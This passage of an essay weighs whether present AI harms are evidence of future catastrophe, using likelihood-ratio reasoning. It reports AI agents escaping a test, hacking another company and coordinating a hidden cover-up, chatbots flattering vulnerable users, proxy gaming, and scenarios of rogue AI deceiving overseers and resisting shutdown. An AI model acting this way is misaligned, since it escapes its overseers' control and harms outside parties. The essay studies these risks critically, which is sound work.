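# The "trend line" argument: present AI harms as evidence for future catastrophic risk

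## What the argument says and who makes it

The trend-line argument is that the harms AI systems have already caused, such as wrongly flagging families for fraud or breaking into a company's servers, are evidence that a future AI catastrophe is more likely. It appears in magazine columns, essays by academics and the writing of people who run AI companies, usually in two or three sentences and rarely with each step explained.

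The trend-line argument treats the harms AI already causes as a reason to worry more about catastrophe, although critics have cited the same harms as a reason to talk about it less. In May 2023, more than 100 professors of AI and some company executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Brauner and Chan (2023), who helped collect the signatures, recall in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the complaint they heard most often afterwards was that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI is already doing.

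Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a recent version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In July 2026, Anthropic's rival OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that pursue a task on a computer with little supervision, got out of a test and hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. Amodei concedes that nobody was harmed and that the economic damage was minimal. But he thinks a more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage even if it were only about as misaligned, meaning that it pursued something other than what its developers or users intended. He says that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

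### From a harm to a forecast

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems cause a certain harm, H, now.
2. H is growing, or it has a cause that nobody has removed.
3. Later AI systems will be more powerful.
4. Therefore a catastrophe is more likely than we would otherwise think.

In Amodei's version, H is an attack by agents on systems that nobody asked them to touch, and the persisting cause is misalignment. He assumes that misalignment stays constant as capability increases, and his forecast depends almost entirely on that assumption. The forecast is too pessimistic if developers get better at aligning models as fast as the models get stronger, and too optimistic if stronger models misbehave more.

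The premise about growth or a lasting cause contains two claims that need different support. A harm can grow just because more people use AI each year, even if the systems themselves get no worse. A cause can also persist while the recorded harm shrinks, because developers fix the symptoms. Counting cases properly is enough to show growth, though it turns out to be hard. Showing a lasting cause requires explaining why the harm happens and why the same cause would produce something far larger in a stronger system.

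The argument can have a modest or a strong conclusion, and it is easy to move from one to the other without noticing. The modest conclusion is that present harms are evidence that a catastrophe is somewhat more likely. This only requires such harms to be somewhat more likely in a world headed for disaster than in one that isn't. The strong conclusion is that the trend leads to a catastrophe, which requires it to continue through systems that may differ in kind from today's and despite every attempt to stop it.

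Amodei doesn't hold the strong conclusion, at least not unconditionally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The 6-to-12-month forecast is therefore a claim about what could happen if nobody changes course.

### Harm, catastrophe and extinction

A present harm is damage to people or property that an AI system in use has already caused or helped to cause. In a well-known case, the Dutch tax administration relied on risk profiles from AI systems, wrongly accused families of fraud and demanded large repayments. Brauner and Chan note that this pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty. Catastrophic risk is the chance of damage, sudden or cumulative, on the scale of a whole society or more. Existential risk is the most extreme form of catastrophic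 risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Writers on every side of the debate use the terms for AI risk loosely. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who takes the danger seriously, appears to treat "catastrophic risk," "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. They also note that Joy Buolamwini, who criticizes the focus on this danger, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without distinguishing them. They propose using "existential" only for extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord also includes a permanent collapse of civilization or an unrecoverable dystopia.

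The wider definition works better for the trend-line argument. Brauner and Chan list entrenched imbalances of power among the problems AI already causes. If that harm became extreme, the result would be a dystopia in which people are still alive, and it would be strange for the definition to exclude that outcome.

The distinction between catastrophe and extinction also matters, because the same incident can be decent evidence for one and almost no evidence for the other. A hijacked internet would be a catastrophe, but it would take several more steps to kill every human, and a swarm of agents hacking a company for a test score is little evidence about those steps.

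### How much one harm can prove

The standard measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio. It is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. At a ratio of 1, the observation is equally likely either way, so it isn't evidence for or against the hypothesis. The further the ratio is above 1, the more the observation supports the hypothesis.

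Suppose someone starts with a 5% estimate that AI is on a dangerous path, one that ends in catastrophe unless something changes. (AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* says the median expert often gives a probability like 5% for extinction or a similar loss of human power, but that most of the expert groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting.) Then a harm appears that had a probability of 0.9 if AI is on a dangerous path and 0.6 if it is not.

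Picture 1,000 possible worlds. In 50 of them AI is on a dangerous path, and the harm appears in 45 of those. In the other 950 it appears in 570. That makes 615 worlds with the harm, of which 45 are dangerous, or about 7.3%. The same answer comes from a one-line formula:

odds afterward = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio = (5 ÷ 95) × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.079

Odds of 0.079 to 1 are a probability of about 7.3%. The estimate has risen by nearly half, but the person who started out thinking that AI is probably on a safe path still thinks so.

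If a harm was very likely either way, with a probability of 0.95 on the dangerous path and 0.9 otherwise, the ratio is about 1.06 and the estimate rises only from 5% to about 5.3%. The severity of the harm doesn't affect this calculation. A harm that ruins thousands of lives can still be very weak evidence of a future catastrophe, because it was almost as likely without the danger. People find this hard to accept, I think understandably, since a terrible event feels as though it must mean something.

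A present harm is evidence for future catastrophe only if its absence would have been evidence against it. Someone who would not have lowered their estimate of the risk had the harm not occurred has no reason to raise it because the harm did occur. In the 0.9-against-0.6 case, the absence of the harm would have lowered the estimate from 5% to about 1.3%.

Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, makes the trend-line argument by comparing rogue AI agents to cockroaches. If you see one cockroach in your apartment, you very likely have an infestation, and Futrelle calls the Hugging Face attack the first cockroach of the summer, with more following. The reasoning is sound for cockroaches. If the chance of seeing one in a given month is 0.5 in an infested apartment and 0.02 in a clean one, a sighting is 25 times as likely in the infested apartment, and a single sighting raises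 a 5% suspicion to about 57%. But the analogy assumes that rogue agents would be rare if AI were on a safe path, which is the point in dispute. Tenants have long experience of both clean and infested apartments, but we have no comparable record of civilizations developing AI.

Futrelle also lists later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta that their agents had hacked other companies. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise an estimate from 5% to about 75%. But these incidents were not very independent, if at all, because the companies build similar agents and test them in similar ways. Once OpenAI's agents had broken out, a second case elsewhere was less surprising on either view, so it adds less evidence than the first.

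In practice, people who disagree about what a harm proves mostly disagree about how likely that harm would be if AI were on a safe path.

### The dispute of September 2026

This question reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives." *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, according to *An Anthropic researcher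 quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the resignation as an incident or hazard in its entry *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026).

Amodei's essay followed within days. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei, while the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of arguing for concentrating power in Anthropic. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, cites a poll of roughly 2,300 people, dated September 9, in which 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The polling firm leans Democratic and has drawn criticism for leading questions, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

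Much of what people said that month was not the trend-line argument. In his posts, Coxon testified to what insiders believe, and Hubinger gave a number without deriving it. Testimony can be evidence, but its weight depends on who gives it. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he quit two months before his equity would have vested, which greatly weakens the charge that he was talking up the company's value. Amodei can't answer that charge in the same way, because his company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

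Motives matter less when assessing the incident itself. OpenAI brought in independent researchers, and their 91-page report, which Futrelle summarizes, describes some 1,200 agents that coordinated the attack and planned a cover-up on secret message boards they had built. One of the researchers, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that compared with earlier hacks the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She was judging how close the incident came to a takeover, which doesn't give the probability of one, because events can get halfway to an outcome with no chance of reaching it.

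### Evidence and priority

Someone who accepts the increase from 5% to 7.3% still has to decide whether a 7.3% chance of catastrophe matters more than families in debt today. That priority depends on values and on what money and law can fix, so people can disagree about it without disputing the probabilities. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), for example, grants that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but still puts present harms first because researchers have limited resources.

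The complaint that existential risk is a distraction is also an argument about priorities. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the industry, has called the existential narrative a diversion by the people who pour money into AI companies. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that doomsday talk fuels a race between nations and lets a narrow group of technologists dominate the discussion of regulation. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (The Intercept, 2026), Lennard writes that the executives' warnings arrived just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. She sets aside the question of what the executives really believe. Richard Seymour, in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), adds a commercial motive, arguing that a machine powerful enough to destroy everyone is also worth enormous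 investment.

Swoboda and colleagues break the complaint into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, lets tech executives dominate policy while they push for self-regulation, helps companies frame the debate around the future, and draws legislators toward systems that don't exist yet. The second is that if it does all that, it distracts from real harms today. For each supposed effect, they ask whether it exists, whether risk talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk, which is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if the complaint were right.

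They conclude that the complaint is largely unsupported, though they allow for some trade-offs. For example, cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. This is fairly convincing for 2023 and 2024, the years their evidence covers, but it can't settle Lennard's charge about one month in 2026. One of the authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Even if Lennard is right that the warnings pulled attention from data centers, that wouldn't make the attack on Hugging Face stronger or weaker evidence.

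### Where people stand

Brauner and Chan argue that present harms and extinction risk "share a common core," and they name two root causes. The first is that developers do not know how to build systems that reliably behave as intended. For example, one American health-care algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom hospitals had historically spent less. The second is that competition rewards companies for releasing systems without enough checks, as when Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which went on to threaten and insult users. They argue that the same two causes could lead to human marginalization or extinction once systems can plan and persuade better than humans.

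This is the lasting-cause form of the argument, and it is stronger as a case for shared remedies than as a forecast. Independent audits could catch a biased algorithm today and a deceptive one later, however likely catastrophe is. But a present harm is evidence of future catastrophe only if it is less likely in a world where AI turns out fine than in one where it causes catastrophe. Institutions chose bad proxies for need long before they had AI, so that harm could be expected in either world.

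Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, accepts that AI is causing harm but rejects the extrapolation to human extinction. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, published two days after Coxon's resignation, defends Coxon against personal attacks and agrees that the companies are guilty of hubris. He argues that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over (he thinks neither is true yet), someone would still have to explain how that leads to the death of every human being, and he says he has never seen anyone do it with any sophistication. He still takes smaller disasters seriously. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports his prediction a few weeks later that AI will cause deaths.

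Marcus's objection applies to the strong conclusion, in its extinction form, and leaves the modest one about catastrophe mostly intact. Franzen holds a similar view for a different reason. He believes that an AI capable of ending humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, which is a much more contestable premise than any of Marcus's, and that the greater danger is people who use AI against other people. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and his co-authors base their doubts on the physical limits a rogue AI would have to overcome and the many points at which researchers could step in.

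Some people who fear a catastrophe don't rest the case on present harms. AI Impacts lists ten arguments for existential risk, and none of them starts from damage that AI has already done. One compares AI to a new species. Humans dominate other animals through superior cognition and coordination, so something superior to humans in both will dominate humans. A counterargument on the same list is that elephants are much smarter than beetles but have not noticeably dominated them. Another argument is that AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them. The argument from black boxes, that developers do not understand the mechanisms inside the systems they train, is the closest to the trend line argument, because present misbehavior could at least illustrate it.

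Most of these arguments don't depend on present harms. The list also tentatively names probable supporters. It credits Cotra with the argument from competent AI agents whose goals conflict with ours, and Amodei with the one from dangerous technologies, based on statements they made in 2023. Both were worried three years before the agents got into Hugging Face, so the attack can only have adjusted an estimate they already had, and refuting the trend-line argument would undo only that adjustment.

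## What links a present harm to a future catastrophe

A present harm can change an estimate of catastrophic risk only if the two are connected, and four connections are plausible. Both may result from developers' poor control over what a trained system will do, or from competitive pressure, the two shared causes that Brauner and Chan name. The catastrophe may be the same kind of harm on a far larger scale. Or the harm may eventually help cause the catastrophe.

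Fixing a present harm, and nothing else, lowers the risk of a future catastrophe if the harm contributes to that risk. But if the harm and the catastrophe only share a cause, the fix can remove a warning sign without reducing the risk.

A shared cause also limits how much a harm can prove. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that catastrophe has a probability of 10% if developers fail to solve the problem of controlling trained systems and 1% if they solve it, and that someone considers failure and success equally likely. Their overall estimate is 5.5%. Then a harm occurs that raises their probability of failure from 50% to 80%:

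new estimate = (0.8 × 10%) + (0.2 × 1%) = 8.2%

More harms of this kind can raise the estimate toward 10% but never past it, because they are evidence only about whether the cause is present, and the cause leads to catastrophe only one time in ten. Someone already sure that the cause is present learns nothing from another example. This is one reason the same news story can alarm a newspaper reader without changing an AI researcher's estimate.

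### The same technical cause

Engineers write a training procedure for a modern AI system rather than writing its behavior line by line. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the system scores well on some measure, and then the engineers test the result. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses whether anyone can predict a system that people have "grown" rather than "crafted."

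Recommendation systems, which decide what posts and videos each user of a platform sees, are the longest-running example. Their developers want people to get something of value from the platform, but they train the system to maximize time spent or clicks because these are easier to measure. The system raises its score by picking enraging, exaggerated and addictive content, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) call proxy gaming in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Some users end up with extreme or conspiratorial beliefs as a result.

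On this argument, later systems will also train on measurable stand-ins for what people want, but they will be better at finding unanticipated ways to score well and will have more power to act on them. The same gap between score and goal that now fills social media feeds with angry posts could then lead to catastrophe.

*‘Yeah, we’re spooked’* (Davis, 2021) reports a bolder claim by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell says that the algorithms manipulate users into behaving more predictably, which increases revenue from clicks, and that this danger is "unfolding now." Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, campaigns against the same systems through the Center for Humane Technology. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) point out in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that the first entry in the center's *Ledger of Harms* covers misinformation,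 conspiracy theories and fake news.

A system that changed people's tastes to make them easier to predict would be much better evidence of a control problem than one that exploited tastes they already had, because it would have found a strategy that nobody designed and that works on its users' minds. But the evidence that deployed systems do this is thin. A platform gains a lot by matching existing tastes, and any extra gain from changing them could easily be too small to detect. To settle the matter, researchers would have to find that repeated exposure to extreme content makes people's clicks more predictable, and that training favors a system for that reason. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, who share the worry, write only that optimizing for engagement "may" shift what users prefer.

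The weaker claim, about exploiting existing tastes, holds up better, and it doesn't require greedy companies. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that so many people seem to regret the time they spend on platforms because platforms infer what people want from what they do, a mistake that even a platform devoted to its users' happiness would make. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) add that irrelevant changes in how a choice is presented can alter what people choose, so behavior is a poor guide to preference. If they are right, better motives alone wouldn't solve the problem.

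But people game proxies without computers too. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, and Hendrycks and colleagues recount how residents cut off the tails and let the rats go. If bad targets are everywhere and have never ended a civilization, another one in a recommendation system is weak evidence of a future catastrophe. The usual reply is that the officials could see tailless rats and stop paying, whereas a system more capable than its overseers might exploit a loophole that they never notice. That could well be true, but it is a premise about future systems, and evidence about today's recommendation systems cannot establish it.

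### The Raine case

In September 2025 Soares made the same argument about a chatbot. Adam Raine, an American teenager, had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents had sued OpenAI. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thinking, and that the company designed it to foster dependence and rushed it to market. OpenAI denies responsibility, and no court had ruled on the claims when Soares spoke. In the *Guardian* article *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots*, Milmo (2025) reports that Soares saw the case as a warning about superintelligent AI. Soares reasoned that ChatGPT's creators had not wanted it to behave like this, so the case exposed a basic problem with controlling the technology.

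The rival explanation is bad product design. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) blames companies for building engaging chatbots without help from mental health professionals, so that the chatbots often validate whatever a vulnerable user thinks. The Conversation (2025) likewise says that developers built nearly all AI models without consulting mental health experts and that nobody monitors the harms. If bad design fully explains these harms, they resemble injuries in a car sold without seat belts and are little evidence about superintelligence.

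If the fault is in the product, ordinary measures such as connecting a user in crisis to a human, limiting long sessions and checking ages should prevent most of the harm. If it is in the training, the harm should return in new forms after each repair, even at companies that are trying hard to prevent it.

The evidence so far points to both. The Straits Times' *Think you have a friend* (2025) describes a man named Irwin who went to the hospital twice for manic episodes, and whose mother found that ChatGPT had been flattering him excessively. Such flattery probably comes from training, because companies tune their models toward the answers people prefer, and people tend to like agreement. OpenAI could therefore have produced it without intending to. OpenAI also acknowledged in August 2025 that its models' safety training could become less reliable in long conversations, which is hard to explain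 as a missing product feature.

On the other hand, letting a distressed user talk to a chatbot for months without a human stepping in is a product decision. After cases like Irwin's, OpenAI hired a full-time clinical psychiatrist to study how its products affect users emotionally, which it could have done before release.

The Straits Times also reports that ChatGPT, when asked to reflect, wrote that it had failed to provide reality checks and had blurred fiction and reality. That answer is worthless as evidence about the cause, because a system that tends to agree with people will also agree that it is to blame.

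Soares is right that training produced a behavior the developers didn't want, so the case supports the technical link, but less strongly than he suggests. Part of the harm has an ordinary explanation, and hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, so some tragedies were likely even with much better models. A flattering chatbot also isn't pursuing a goal of its own against its developers' wishes. Laboratory tests of misaligned behavior provide more direct evidence about whether models do that.

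### The same institutional cause

Someone who thinks the Raine case was purely a failure of product design can still find it worrying, because the companies that released chatbots without consulting psychiatrists are also building the most powerful AI systems. On this view, a present harm is evidence of how companies behave when they are in a hurry and how little regulators do about it, and the technology itself hardly matters.

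Microsoft is a good case because it made a similar mistake twice. In 2016 its Twitter bot Tay began writing hateful posts within 24 hours of its release. Its Bing chatbot, launched in February 2023, threatened users. At the Bing launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today." In an internal email quoted by Hendrycks and colleagues, the executive Sam Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later.

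Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 did less visible harm but is more relevant to catastrophe. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other companies promised to give government safety institutes access to new models before release. According to Imagining the Digital Future's *The story of AI might be this*, Britain's AI Security Institute got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after it was public, and sixty members of Parliament signed a letter calling this a dangerous precedent. Google insisted that it had honored its commitments. The dispute concerns the procedure meant to catch dangerous behavior in advance, so we don't have to extrapolate from one kind of safety to another.

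Other industries show the same pattern. Ford designed and built the Pinto in 25 months, with a gas tank that could explode in a rear collision, and Boeing's rushed response to Airbus led to two crashes that killed 346 people. These precedents make it close to certain that companies cut corners under pressure, so another AI scandal adds little evidence for that claim.

Competition may not be the main cause. Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss Chernobyl, the Challenger explosion and a 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory that killed at least 66 people. All three disasters happened in state-run projects under little competitive pressure. If organizations can fail this badly with little competition, ending the AI race would remove only some of the danger.

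The main reason to doubt the institutional link is that institutions learn. Aviation regulators wrote many of their rules after crashes, and OpenAI hired its psychiatrist after users got hurt. A company also has far more to lose from a catastrophe than from an embarrassing chatbot, so one that is careless about the chatbot might still work to prevent the catastrophe.

One reply is that people can knowingly accept an enormous risk. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who accept a 10% chance of human extinction because they expect a 99% chance of losing a war if they hold back from AI weapons. The other reply is that learning from accidents only works if you survive the first one. Airlines became safe by learning from a long series of crashes, each of which destroyed a plane or two but left the industry intact. The record of institutions is therefore fairly reassuring about dangers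 that come with a warning and a second chance, but much less reassuring about a catastrophe that doesn't.

### The same harm at a larger scale

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic risks into malicious use, racing, organizational accidents and rogue AI, and use invented stories to describe how a small example of each might escalate. Asking what could go wrong is sensible in risk management, but it doesn't yield a probability. A fair way to judge the stories is to check how much of each has already happened.

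For malicious use, the small example is a 2022 experiment. Researchers changed an AI system that designed harmless medicines so that it rewarded toxicity, and within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. In the paper's scenario, an extremist group uses a leaked biology model to design a virus, produces it in quantity and releases it in carefully chosen places, killing millions. The experiment is a real example of the design step, at least for chemicals. But a list of molecules is still far from a weapon, and even a working weapon may not kill on that scale. The cult Aum Shinrikyo already had the motive and a working nerve agent when it attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, and it killed 13 people.

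The authors expect AI to make such attacks more likely by increasing the number of people who could carry them out. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people can now create new pathogens, and argue that the risk is proportional to that number, which AI assistants could multiply many times. That is true only if the newcomers are as likely to attempt an attack as the people who already have the skills. They could be more or less likely, and nobody has good data on this.

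On the risks of an AI race, "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" describes a "flash war," in which one country's automated defenses respond to a false alarm, the other side's systems retaliate, and the war is over before any human understands how it began. In Libya in 2020, armies probably used drones that attack without human oversight. Runaway feedback between automated systems has happened in finance, where trading algorithms wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes in the Flash Crash of 2010. Markets recovered quickly, but a bombed city would not. No two countries have yet let machines fight each other without people deciding when to strike. The best-known false alarm, in the Soviet Union in 1983, came to nothing because an officer named Stanislav Petrov distrusted it.

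During a code cleanup at OpenAI, researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the reward they were using to train a helpful model, and overnight it learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text. The harm ended there. For the same mistake to cause a catastrophe, it would have to affect a system with dangerous abilities and go unnoticed until the system had spread beyond the company's control.

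Events have moved fastest on rogue AI. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (2023) included the example of an agent that was supposed to win a boat race but instead circled, hitting the same three targets for points, sometimes while on fire. In its account of later systems, an agent with a flawed goal would seek resources, deceive its overseers and resist attempts to stop it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face completed a good part of that sequence. No AI system has yet been reported to have kept money, computers or copies of itself despite a determined effort to shut it down.

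An early step is informative only if someone doubted that it could happen. Many people doubted that agents would conspire to hide a break-in, as they did in the Hugging Face attack, but few doubted that a drug-design program could find poisons. The attack should therefore change risk estimates more than the toxic molecules did.

A small harm often stays small for a reason, and that reason might also hold for large harms. At OpenAI, for example, someone came in to work, read what the model was writing and fixed the bug. But software, unlike most dangerous things, takes almost no effort to copy, and a company can't recall a model once it has leaked. A harm could therefore grow very large without any new invention. Engineers estimate the likelihood of rare accidents from partly completed ones using precursor analysis, which is also the method for estimating how likely the remaining steps are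 here.

### When the harm helps to cause the catastrophe

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat present harms as causes of catastrophe, rather than as signs of it, as in the arguments so far. They borrow Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that may not threaten humanity by itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens our ability to respond to one. War between great powers is the standard example, since it could push countries toward using nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI already in use can also be a risk factor, even if it never reaches human-level intelligence.

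One proposed pathway starts with recommendation systems, which spread misinformation and polarize voters. Legislatures then can't agree on laws and many people ignore public health advice, which makes the next pandemic deadlier and climate change worse. Another pathway starts with countries competing over AI, which raises the chance of nuclear war, draws money and attention away from other dangers and tempts developers to skimp on safety. In the shortest pathway, AI surveillance of the whole population could keep a repressive regime in power permanently, which is already an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition.

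They draw this as a diagram with arrows. Rivalry between countries affects five of their six sources of risk and surveillance affects only one, which they take as a tentative reason to study rivalry first. But the arrows don't show how large each effect is. One runs from the energy used in training AI to climate change, for which they cite a figure of 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide for a single language model. That is less than a hundred-millionth of what the world emits in a year. AI uses far more energy now, but the example shows that a pathway can be real and carry almost no risk. They acknowledge that any ranking is speculative without numbers. They also mostly leave out AI's benefits, so their analysis can't show whether present AI raises existential risk on balance.

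*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a catastrophe made up largely of harms like those AI already causes. Smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh calls this the accumulative hypothesis and contrasts it with the decisive hypothesis, in which the catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence taking control.

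Decisive and accumulative catastrophes come about in quite different ways. In the decisive case, a single system has access to almost everything, including factories, finance and power grids. Each resource it acquires makes it better at acquiring the next, and nothing counteracts this. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each damage a few institutions. The damage spreads through the connections between institutions, and each round of damage leaves society less able to repair the next.

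Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of global wealth, and deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, people distrust every official announcement, governments can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

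In this story, the accumulated harms prevent recovery. But according to the theory, a modest shock can bring down a weakened society, and the shock in the story is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents. That would be a catastrophe even in a healthy world, so we can't tell from the scenario how much the earlier harms add.

One objection is that societies correct slow harms. Civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and people have usually had time to respond to gradual damage with laws, new habits and new technology. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilization, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the world economy recovered, so the example also supports the objection.

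Kasirzadeh's theory already contains a better reply. Societies correct slow harms through courts, newspapers, elections and scientific institutions, which misinformation and surveillance damage. A harm that weakens these institutions is more dangerous than one of the same size that doesn't. The dispute then depends on whether AI weakens them faster than they can adapt, and nobody has measured that. There is no measure of resilience comparable to climate scientists' measurements of the carbon dioxide accumulated in the atmosphere. Kasirzadeh calls for simulations and early-warning indicators, and concedes that researchers don't yet know how the feedback loops would interact.

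One can take the harms in this account seriously without expecting the collapse. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They too want researchers to look more closely at how society uses AI now, including who owns and controls the infrastructure, because any future involving AI must develop from those conditions.

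### Bias, deepfake fraud and chatbots

In 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in the *Washington Post* that we should be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now." He cited lost jobs and the surveillance of Uyghurs in China, and urged readers to stop worrying about evil superintelligence. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, Scott Alexander replied that AI's present harms don't rule out future ones, just as the fact that climate change is worsening hurricanes today doesn't mean it can't cause famines in 2100.

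Alexander is right about that, but the rest of his reply also raises a problem for the trend-line argument. He points out that electricity also put people out of work, spread propaganda and helped police states, because any general technology makes wrongdoing more efficient. Superintelligence worries him instead because it would be a new kind of actor whose ethics we only partly control. If he is right, most harms from narrow AI (systems built for one task) are weak evidence for or against danger from superintelligence. He does see a practical connection, since research into how parole algorithms reach decisions could later help reveal whether a more powerful system is hiding its goals.

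*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a broader connection, arguing that research on bias, privacy and misinformation belongs to the same field as research on catastrophe because all of it aims to reduce harm from AI. That is a good reason for researchers to work together, but it doesn't show that present harms will lead to a catastrophe, just as a rise in cancer doesn't mean that heart disease will rise too, although both belong to medicine.

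Each harm has to be tested separately, by asking whether its cause would also contribute to the catastrophe and whether the harm would have been much less likely without that cause.

Algorithmic bias is weak evidence that humans will lose control of AI. The American health-care algorithm identified fewer than half as many Black patients for extra care as it should have because its developers chose a bad target, a kind of mistake that long predates AI. The algorithm worked as they had specified, and they could replace the target once researchers had found the problem. Bias is somewhat better evidence about a different catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that powerful AI could lock in the moral defects of its time, and ask readers to imagine systems trained on the values of the 1960s. An algorithm that carries past discrimination into future decisions is a small example of this, though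 it doesn't show that such defects would become permanent.

Deepfake fraud shares almost no technical cause with misaligned AI. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. The software did what the criminals wanted, so the case is evidence about malicious use, and fairly good evidence that criminals adopt new AI tools quickly. It is weaker evidence about mass killing, because fraud depends on living victims with money, and far fewer people want to start a pandemic than want to steal.

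Fraud might also contribute to an accumulative catastrophe by destroying trust. Once convincing fakes are common, a guilty politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, which Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call the "liar's dividend." But they note that successful disinformation campaigns have relied mainly on "cheap fakes," which don't need advanced AI. They mean this as a warning of how much worse things could get, but it also suggests that trust was eroding anyway and that AI's share was still small when they wrote in 2022.

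Of the three, chatbot harm is the best evidence about loss of control. The fawning seems to come from the way companies train their models, even though they didn't ask for it, and they train more capable models in much the same way. But the likelihood ratio is probably not far above 1, because people often flatter each other for profit and a product that pleases its customers doesn't need an unusual explanation. The Hugging Face attack is much stronger evidence, because the agents acted on their own against people who had not asked for anything. That makes them close to the new kind of actor Alexander had in mind.

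People's trust in chatbots could also contribute to a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that whoever controls an artificial friend could use it to spread personalized disinformation. Character.AI alone had more than 20 million monthly users in 2025, according to The Conversation. The Raine and Irwin cases are evidence that chatbots can harm vulnerable people, but neither case involved anyone using a chatbot to influence people's politics.

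## What rising incident counts show

The trend-line argument assumes that a present harm is growing or has a cause that nobody has removed. People who say it is growing usually cite counts of incidents, meaning recorded events in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did, or acted against its user's intentions. The main counts have all risen steeply. But each depends on what people reported and where the compilers looked, so a rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI, or more attention to incidents.

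### How the records are made

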